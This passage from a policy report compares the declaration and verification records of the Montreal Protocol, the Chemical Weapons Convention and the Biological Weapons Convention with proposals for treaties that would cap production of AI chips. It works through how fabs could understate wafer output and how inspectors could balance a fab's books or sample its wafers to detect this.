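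For more than a decade, the pool and the treaty provided two sets of figures for the same countries. In 1989 governments reported 4 percent more CFC-11 than AFEAS's members did, and in 2002 they reported 52 percent more. The gap shrank from about 12,300 tonnes to 3,500, but production shrank much faster. Campbell and colleagues could tell that one set was inaccurate but not which one. The comparison was also a limited test because the same firms supplied most of the data in both sets.

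### CFC-11 that no state had declared

Measurements of the air provided a check that didn't depend on the firms at all. CFC-11 mixes through the whole lower atmosphere and lasts about 50 years, so scientists can work backward from its concentration:

emissions = amount the air loses naturally + change in the amount in the air

Suppose the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes of a gas and loses a fiftieth of it, 100,000 tonnes, each year. If the total falls by 45,000 tonnes in a year, new emissions must have been 55,000 tonnes, and if it falls by only 32,000, they must have been 68,000. Campbell and colleagues put the uncertainty of such estimates for CFC-11 at about 10 percent.

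In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent, though governments had declared almost no production since 2006.

CFC-11 emissions alone do not prove new production, because old refrigerators and foam still hold large quantities of the gas and release it slowly. Campbell and colleagues had already noted in 2005 that measured emissions were well above what known sources could explain. But a sudden increase was harder to attribute to aging foam. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a new source in the north.

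A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. Reporters and campaigners had by then found Chinese foam makers who said they used CFC-11. The Chinese government inspected factories and dismantled illegal production sites, and by 2019 emissions from the region had returned to about their earlier level. The source of the rest of the increase remains uncertain, partly because few stations are close enough to other industrial regions to detect their emissions.

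Independent measurement clearly succeeded here, but about six years passed between the rise in emissions and the first publication. The measurements also could not identify a factory or show whether a state had lied or had not known about the production. The illegal producers had hidden from their own government too, so an honest official could have declared zero production.

A similar gap has opened for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that plants produce as waste when they make HCFC-22. A 2016 amendment to the Protocol requires them to destroy it. Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* reports that air samples from Gosan, on a South Korean island, suggest large Chinese emissions continued after China ratified the amendment in 2021. EIA, an environmental campaign group, attributes up to half of the global gap in 2015–22 to China, and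 complains that commercial confidentiality kept the treaty's technical experts from explaining the rest. EIA wants stricter enforcement, so it has an interest in stressing failures, but it also acknowledges that emissions fell after 2019. The parties have since revised their reporting forms in Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/12*, which can help with omissions but can't correct false reports.

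Of the three treaties, the Montreal Protocol comes closest to isolating the effect of a legal duty to report, because AFEAS covered the same chemicals in the same years without one. In 2002, governments reported 144,800 tonnes of HCFC-22 from countries missing from the AFEAS data. The legal duty was not the only reason to report, however, since developing countries that did so could also get money to convert their factories. The Protocol's record also isolates what independent checks add to detection, because atmospheric measurements revealed CFC-11 that was absent from the declarations. The effect of penalties can't be isolated in the same way. China faced embarrassment and pressure but no formal sanction, and it acted after the gas had been found, so detection and the fear of consequences worked together. Nor does the record show whether confidentiality made reports more honest, because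 no comparable group of states reported without it.

### Chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a much more detailed declaration system. Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses in plastics, pesticides or ink, so the treaty lets firms make them but requires states to declare the plants. It sorts chemicals into schedules by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents, have hardly any commercial use. The rules for the other schedules apply to yearly quantities.

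| Chemicals | Declaration threshold | Declared output | Threshold for routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, mostly direct ingredients | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Exact quantities, plus the plant's capacity | Ten times the declaration threshold |
| Schedule 3, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes | One of five ranges, from 30–200 tonnes to over 100,000 | 200 tonnes |
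| Most other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | One of three ranges, from under 1,000 tonnes to over 10,000 | 200 tonnes |

Capacity was as hard to define for chemical plants as it is for fabs, and the negotiators put a definition in the treaty. A plant's capacity is the most it has produced in a test run under conditions set for maximum output. If nobody has run such a test, the owner calculates the figure from the plant's design. Each declaration of capacity refers to one named chemical and one process, so a plant cannot pick the product that gives the more convenient number. A similar rule would require the fab in the earlier example, which can start either 10 Lion wafers or 15 Antelope wafers, to declare both figures.

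The ranges protect business information by keeping exact production figures out of the declarations. A competitor that saw a Schedule 3 declaration could learn that a plant made between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes, but not whether it was nearly idle. States can also classify what they submit at one of three levels, and staff of the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), must keep it secret. During an inspection, a company can cover equipment or restrict access to some rooms as long as it offers the inspectors another way to answer their question.

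Inspectors compare a site with its declaration, examine records and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. They give 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 site and 120 hours for less sensitive sites. In the years before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year, including 169 at the more than 4,000 sites that make other organic chemicals. At that rate, each of these sites would be inspected about once every 25 years on average, so a firm might reasonably expect a small misstatement to go unnoticed. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, but no state used this right in the treaty's first 25 years.

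Late and incomplete declarations have been a problem from the start. Each state's initial industry declarations were due 30 days after the treaty took effect for that state. The United States, which had pressed hard for the treaty, submitted its own about three years late, in 2000, when inspectors were already visiting chemical plants in other countries. Congress did not pass the necessary law until October 1998, and the Commerce Department issued its rules at the end of 1999. By 2007 enough other states were missing their annual deadlines that the OPCW's Executive Council passed a decision urging them to report on time.

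The OPCW can also compare states' declarations with each other. When one state exports a scheduled chemical to another, both should report the quantity, but their figures often differ. Many of the differences have innocent causes, such as a shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January, or different rules on mixtures. Matching data is therefore hard to get even from states that are not trying to deceive.

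Deliberate concealment has mostly involved weapons programs, not commercial plants. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, then amended its declaration repeatedly as inspectors found evidence inconsistent with it. In 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's vote and some of its other rights, the first time they had done so to any member. The Assad government still never submitted a complete declaration.

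The Convention's record in the United States suggests that a treaty duty on the state was not enough by itself to get companies to report. For about three years the treaty bound the American government, but no national law required companies to file declarations. The declarations arrived within months of the final rules. This is only one country's experience, though, and some of the delay reflected a dispute in Congress over the treaty.

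The effects of inspection and confidentiality are much harder to separate. Both applied from the beginning, and firms may have accepted inspectors only because the treaty protected their secrets. It's also impossible to judge the accuracy of the industry declarations without another source for the true figures. The effect of penalties can't be isolated either, because states that reported late generally faced none, and the only suspension was of a government that was at war and had used chemical weapons.

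### Biological reports without verification

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange yearly reports, called confidence-building measures, which they expanded in 1991. The reports are due on April 15 and cover high-security laboratories, defensive research, unusual outbreaks of disease, past weapons programs and factories that make human vaccines.

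A state reports a vaccine factory's name and location and the diseases that its vaccines cover. It does not have to report capacity or output. Biological production would be hard to control by quantity anyway, because a small culture can grow into a large one in days. A state can publish its report or restrict it to other members, and many restrict it.

Members made the reports a political commitment instead of a legal one, and for decades most didn't submit them. About 40 members reported in a typical year in the 1990s, 72 of 163 in 2010, and about 85 of 183 in 2019. More than 100 reported in 2023, roughly 55 percent of the membership, and more than half did so the following year. A missing report doesn't always mean that a state is hiding something, since many small states have little to declare and few officials to fill in the forms.

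Countries that submit reports do not always report honestly. The Soviet Union submitted reports from the first year, 1987, while running the largest biological weapons program in history. During the years that followed, no inspector had the right to visit the laboratories. In its 1992 report, Russia admitted that an offensive program had existed, but other governments considered its account incomplete.

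Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent several years negotiating a protocol with compulsory declarations and facility visits. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch violators and would put confidential business information and defensive research at risk. American drug companies had lobbied against intrusive visits. Chemical companies had accepted inspections a decade earlier, so confidentiality concerns don't always block verification, but a maker of new drugs may have more to lose from a visit than a maker of common solvents.

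About half the members submit biological reports after almost four decades of encouragement, which provides a baseline for reporting without a legal duty, checks or penalties. The reports are also the closest thing to a test of confidentiality alone, since every state can keep its report from the public, and that option has not persuaded the other members to submit one. The treaty has never had a duty, checks or penalties, so its record can't be used to measure what they would add. The Chemical Weapons Convention has all three, along with a much larger staff, so a comparison between the treaties would not separate their effects. Legal duty, checks, penalties and confidentiality all stayed the same while the number of biological reports rose, so the increase must have another cause, most likely practical help. In 2006 the members agreed to create a small support unit, which opened the next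 year to remind states of the deadline and assist them, and an online form later made reporting easier.

### How chips differ

TSMC, Samsung and Intel make nearly all chips at the newest nodes, so AFEAS's rule of withholding figures for three or fewer firms could leave nothing to publish. Adding related products together, as the Montreal Protocol does, would hide the firms' figures, but the totals would not show how many of the wafers were advanced. Ranges as wide as those for chemicals would be too coarse for a cap on production, because a fab that started 11,000 wafers a month and one that started 99,000 would both fall between 10,000 and 100,000.

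Secrecy also matters more to a chipmaker than it did to a CFC producer. CFC-11 was a decades-old commodity when the Protocol took effect, and its producers were preparing to replace it, so disclosing their output revealed little about their future business. TSMC regards its capacity by node as a trade secret, and a government with a large stake in its national chipmaker may take a similar view. To check a capacity figure, an inspector would have to see production records, and perhaps the tools themselves, in the most closely guarded part of the factory.

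Finally, atmospheric measurements would not reveal undeclared wafer production. Fabs release small amounts of long-lived fluorinated gases, which they use to etch wafers and clean equipment, and scientists can measure some of these worldwide. But display-panel makers and aluminum smelters release some of the same gases, and a fab with good exhaust treatment can destroy most of what it uses. A rise in one of these gases could mean more wafers, worse exhaust treatment or more emissions from another industry, whereas a rise in CFC-11 pointed to a substance that almost nobody was allowed to make. A secret fab is less likely than a secret CFC-11 plant, because the illegal CFC-11 came from small, cheap workshops and an advanced fab costs billions of dollars, but this does little to expose false figures from a known fab.

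## Proposed declarations of wafer output, tested against the record

Since 2023, researchers have drafted several international agreements to limit the most powerful AI systems. Most depend on controlling the specialized chips that train and run these systems, so somebody would have to count the chips as fabs make them. The drafts go into much more detail on what happens to a finished chip than on what a fab would report.

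### What the proposals ask of fabs

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Six would track chip production, three would send inspectors into fabs and two would cap output. The comparison covers only technical feasibility and leaves out commercial, legal and sovereignty problems, the kind that SICAS ran into.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty meant to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people at every mental task. An international technical body would coordinate monitoring that "will start with fabrication" and follow each new AI chip until it is installed in a declared data center. Where tracking isn't feasible, "production of AI chips will be halted." A council, initially the United States and China, could also limit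 the number of AI chips made each year. But the draft doesn't specify what a fab would have to report. It leaves the monitoring methods, and even the definition of an AI chip production facility, to future annexes.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives a fuller list of demands, as an illustration rather than a recommendation. The list begins with "accountancy reporting" of AI chips and of the machines that make them. Baker considers that a state might cheat by declaring its machines but understating their output, hiding extra machines in a declared fab, or building a secret fab. To catch understated production, Baker suggests putting instruments on the machines or their power supply, monitoring the fab's purchases of materials, and checking what leaves the site.

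Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, propose inspections to determine "the quantity and nature of chips produced." *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists inspections that would hold fabs to "a maximum number of chips." Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a directory of who owns each AI chip. Chips missing from that directory would go undetected unless someone compared it with an independent count of what the fabs made.

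Some of the 2026 proposals focus less on quantities. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests working with TSMC, Intel, SMIC and Samsung to check that new chips don't come from forbidden research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes first placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. He lists coordination between governments as a later step that has to take "the challenges of verifying compliance" seriously.

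Several proposals assume that capacity figures exist or would be easy to get. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would have inspectors check that fabs "have the manufacturing capacity claimed." This presupposes that each fab has made a claim and that everyone agrees on what capacity means. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could bound a fab's output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. Such a bound would be loose, partly because wafers differ in how many layers they need from each kind of machine. A machine that can print 90,000 wafer layers a month can process at most 6,000 wafers if each needs 15 layers from that kind of machine, but only 3,600 if each needs 25.

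Koopmanschap and Barten consider production monitoring feasible because the supply chain is concentrated. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one firm, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns. Concentration makes the fabs easier to find, but it may also make their owners less willing to report, since it is a likely reason the two big foundries left SICAS.

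### The pessimistic argument

A pessimist could argue that, since firms left a pool that published only totals and kept their individual figures secret, they must have found even the totals too revealing. On this view, firms would resist a treaty that demanded much finer data, or file false figures if required to report.

Some firms left, but most stayed, and McClean estimated that those that stayed still owned more than half of world capacity. This is only mildly reassuring, because a treaty on AI chips could do without most of them more easily than without TSMC.

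It is less certain whether they left because the totals revealed too much. TSMC and UMC gave reasons that support this explanation, but Nanya gave none.

TSMC told EE Times that it still gave investors general information on utilization by fab, so it did not object to all detailed disclosure. But a treaty would need the capacity figures by node that TSMC withheld, so pessimists are probably right to expect resistance, though not simply because the data are more detailed.

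The best argument against pessimism about declarations is that firms may be willing to show a government what they would refuse to show rivals. Chemical companies have accepted treaty inspectors, and TSMC answered the US Commerce Department's request in 2021, though it withheld information about specific customers. A pessimist can reply that a treaty's members include foreign governments with their own chipmakers. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would oversee the technical body. Intel and SMIC, which are based in those countries, compete with TSMC for foundry work. TSMC might well see little difference between reporting to that body and reporting to a rival.

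The prediction that firms would file false figures has the least support in the record. No published source documents a false return to SICAS, but no audit of the returns has been published either. The prediction rests on firms' incentives to misreport, which would be stronger under a cap on output than they were under SICAS.

### The optimistic argument

An optimist could argue from the same events that firms left SICAS because rivals could read the results and they faced no penalty for leaving. On this view, the same firms would report under a treaty that kept the data from rivals and made reporting compulsory.

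Companies could certainly leave without penalty. The most likely motive for TSMC and UMC was to avoid exposing their figures to rivals, but that doesn't explain why they left in 2011. Since nobody has identified the cause, a treaty can't be counted on to remove it.

A treaty would also only partly remove the option to leave. A firm couldn't withdraw, but its government could, or could refuse to join. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave. Their draft therefore requires the council to approve every transfer of equipment for making AI chips, even between members.

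Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, poses a special difficulty because many governments don't recognize it as a state. Scher and colleagues point to its position under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan isn't a party, but it accepts inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under a three-way agreement that includes the United States. A similar arrangement for fabs might work, but the most important declarations in the system would then depend on a side agreement.

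A firm that can't leave can still resist by bargaining over definitions, delaying its reports or misreporting. The imaginary fab that can start either 10 Lion wafers or 15 Antelope wafers shows why a firm would bargain over the definition of capacity. Suppose a treaty limits each fab to 80 percent of its declared capacity. If the fab declares 10, it can start 8 Lion wafers. If it declares 15, its limit is 12, so the cap doesn't limit its Lion production at all. Under a different rule, such as one that closed the largest fabs first, the owner would prefer to declare 10.

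Delay can be just as effective, as the late American declarations of chemical plants showed. The draft AI treaty allows 120 days to register existing chip clusters but sets no deadline for fabs.

The optimist can reply that these problems are easier to deal with than a walkout. When TSMC left SICAS, its figures disappeared from the total, whereas a dispute over a definition at least leaves a number that inspectors can question. Negotiators can also settle the definition in the treaty, as they did for chemical plants. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a fab couldn't make AI chips until its tracking was in place, so delay would be expensive. But stopping TSMC's production would also hurt its customers, most of all the American firms that design AI chips, so TSMC might doubt that governments would do it.

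The optimist's point about free exit is therefore well supported. But any member of SICAS that disliked a definition could leave instead of fighting it, so the record of voluntary reporting contains no evidence of how a chipmaker behaves when it has to stay.

### What SICAS collected and what a treaty would need

SICAS data would not have been enough to enforce a cap on AI chips, even if every chipmaker had stayed in the program and reported honestly.

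| | SICAS | A treaty that caps AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | One worldwide return per firm | A return for each fab |
| Process | In 2009, the finest class was everything below 80nm | Each advanced process separately |
| What is counted | Capacity and wafers started | Also wafers finished and scrapped, and working chips |
| Outsourced work | Left out | Followed from the fab to packaging and assembly |
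| Timing | Quarterly, about seven weeks after the quarter ended | Monthly or continuous |
| Checks | None described | Inspections, instruments and comparison with other records |
| Coverage | Firms that chose to join | All advanced fabs, including those in states outside the treaty |

Fabs probably already record much of the missing detail. They have to track each batch of wafers and its next step, and they count working chips during testing. SICAS members reduced such records to weekly averages because that was all they had to report. Collecting better data would therefore depend mainly on permission and trust.

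States outside the treaty are harder to cover. SICAS left out firms that didn't join, but a treaty can't leave out states that don't join, because production could move there. The draft by Scher and colleagues would deny those states AI chips and the equipment to make them. A treaty body would still need to estimate what their existing fabs produce. It could use a commercial database such as SEMI's as a checklist, although vendors have been late to list some Chinese plants.

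Intelligence agencies would probably have to find the rest. Baker counts four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be secret nuclear facilities, and in three of them (Syria, North Korea and Iran) it acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies. For now, a false return from a declared fab is a more plausible worry than a secret fab. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could build a fab that makes the most advanced AI chips without being noticed.

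### What one percentage point can hide

Suppose a fab runs at its full capacity of 100,000 300mm wafer starts a month, about a tenth of SEMI's estimate of world capacity at 7nm and below. One percentage point of its utilization is 1,000 wafers a month.

The number of chips on those wafers depends on the size of the chip. A common approximation divides the area of the wafer by the area of the chip and subtracts the incomplete chips at the rim:

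chips per wafer ≈ (wafer area ÷ chip area) − (π × wafer diameter ÷ √(2 × chip area))

Large AI chips measure around 800 square millimeters. At that size the formula gives 88.4 − 23.6, or 64 whole chips per wafer. If 60 percent of them work, the 1,000 wafers yield

1,000 × 64 × 0.60 = 38,400 chips a month

With a yield of 40 percent the figure would be 25,600, and with 80 percent it would be 51,200.

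Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster with more than 16 H100s, AI chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022. If each diverted chip were as powerful as an H100, one month's diversion would fill 2,400 clusters of exactly 16, just below that threshold. The same chips could instead fill almost four data centers of about 10,000 chips each, roughly the smallest size that satellites reliably detect, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

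The diverted chips would need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging before they could be used, and only a few companies supply either at scale. A treaty that also tracked memory and packaging would offer more chances to detect the diversion, so the example mainly shows the limits of relying on wafer figures alone.

A utilization rate would be especially unlikely to expose it. If the firm leaves the 1,000 wafers out of its return, its declared utilization drops from 100 to 99 percent, a change that could occur at any fab in an ordinary month. The firm can avoid even that drop by declaring a capacity of 99,000, which keeps the rate at 100 percent. Inspectors would have trouble proving that the lower capacity was false, because capacity depends on the assumed product mix and isn't a hard ceiling. In 2001, Semiconductor Digest described a chart TSMC had shown investors, in which its fabs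 ran above 100 percent for several quarters in a row.

Rounding alone could hide half that amount. If a firm reports utilization to the nearest whole percent, as UMC does for its investors, its actual output could be up to 500 wafers higher or lower than the figure implies, enough for 19,200 chips.

The firm could also declare all 100,000 starts but record 1,000 of them as phone processors, and its reported utilization would still be accurate. Or, if the whole fab made AI chips, it could report every wafer correctly and claim a yield of 59.4 percent instead of 60. That would account for all 38,400 missing chips, and yields vary by more than this for ordinary reasons.

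Inspectors would do better to balance the fab's books, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium:

missing wafers = unfinished at the start + started − finished − scrapped − unfinished at the end

Say the fab holds 250,000 unfinished wafers at the start of the month, because each takes about two and a half months to make. During the month it starts 100,000, finishes 97,000 and scraps 1,500. It should have 251,500 unfinished wafers at the end of the month, so if inspectors find 250,500, they know 1,000 are missing. The method fails if the firm also understates its starts, so inspectors would need their own count of starts, from instruments on the machines or from purchases of blank wafers.

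They could look for mislabeled wafers by sampling. Baker uses a formula for the number of random checks that give a probability p of finding at least one false item:

checks ≈ log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − share of items that are false)

If 1 percent of the wafers are mislabeled, about 230 checks give a 90 percent chance of catching one. Fabs usually move 300mm wafers in boxes of up to 25, and a cheat would probably mislabel whole boxes, so inspectors should spread the 230 checks across 230 boxes instead of checking many wafers from a few boxes. They would also need to distinguish an AI chip from a phone processor partway through production.

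Inspecting what leaves a chip plant would be harder than it was for missiles. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any vehicle leaving a designated plant that was large enough to carry a missile. One person can carry a box of 25 wafers, which in this example holds 960 working chips.

The speed of reporting also matters. SICAS published its data for the second quarter of 2009 on August 18. A diversion that began on April 1 could have run for 20 weeks before the figures came out. At 1,000 wafers a month, enough wafers for about 177,000 chips would have entered production by then.

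### Choices in designing a declaration

Firms probably care most about who receives the data. A neutral inspectorate would expose them less than direct exchange between governments, and it may be better suited to continuous monitoring. In the past treaties that AMC Insights (2026) compared, inspectors from international institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states did when they inspected each other. TSMC would presumably also accept cameras and sensors in a fab more readily than regular visits by Chinese or American engineers.

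The inspectorate doesn't have to hold all the records. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes using cryptographic commitments for AI computations. A commitment is a short string of characters that a party computes from its data and that doesn't reveal the data. A fab could use commitments too. Each day it would compute a string from its production log and send the inspectorate only the string, so most of its secrets would stay at the fab. If inspectors later asked for a particular day's log, they could recompute the string to check whether anyone had altered the log. A firm could still write a false log, but it would have to do so before knowing which days the inspectors would choose.

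The parties should settle definitions before the duty to report begins. Once it has begun, every firm would know which definition suits it, and its government would have a reason to take its side. Counts of actual wafers are harder to dispute than capacity figures, so a declaration could start with those counts. For capacity, a fab could declare a figure for each of a few reference products, along with a list of its machines. SICAS's rule that outsourced wafers are counted by the firm that makes them is worth keeping because it prevents double counting.

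SICAS members reported in the same size classes that SICAS published, so it had to trade detail against secrecy when it set the width of those classes. A treaty body can collect data in narrow categories and publish it in wide ones, or not publish it at all. It needs the narrow categories to detect diversion. A diversion of 1,000 wafers is about 0.1 percent of SEMI's estimate for the world at 7nm and below, but 5 percent of a production line that starts 20,000 wafers a month on one process.

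A treaty could also offer benefits to members, as SEMI's pools do and SICAS did not. Giving chipmakers a detailed report on their rivals would bring back the problems with competition law, so the benefit would have to be something else. Scher and colleagues propose access to chips, with sales between members presumed approved and sales to outsiders presumed denied. This should appeal to countries that buy AI chips, but less to a country that can make its own, such as China, whose domestic supply chain Scher and colleagues describe as emerging. SICAS had a similar weakness, since the largest foundry probably had the least need for a report on foundry capacity.

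The last choice is who audits the declarations. For exports of AI chips, IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* considers checks by the US government, the exporting company, or independent auditors accredited by the government, though no such accreditation exists yet. For fabs, relying on the company alone would repeat what seems to have been SICAS's practice. Checks by the company's own government would be stronger, but that government might want the diverted chips. This leaves independent or international auditors, who would need years of access and expertise in a field where most experts have worked for one of the firms.

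Inspections would also need to avoid stopping production. Baker estimates that inspecting AI chips would cost not much more, as a share of world output, than nuclear inspections do, but warns that the cost could be far higher if verifying production meant interrupting the fabs. In the example, losing one day of production a month would reduce the fab's output by about 3,300 wafers, more than three times the number the audit was meant to find.
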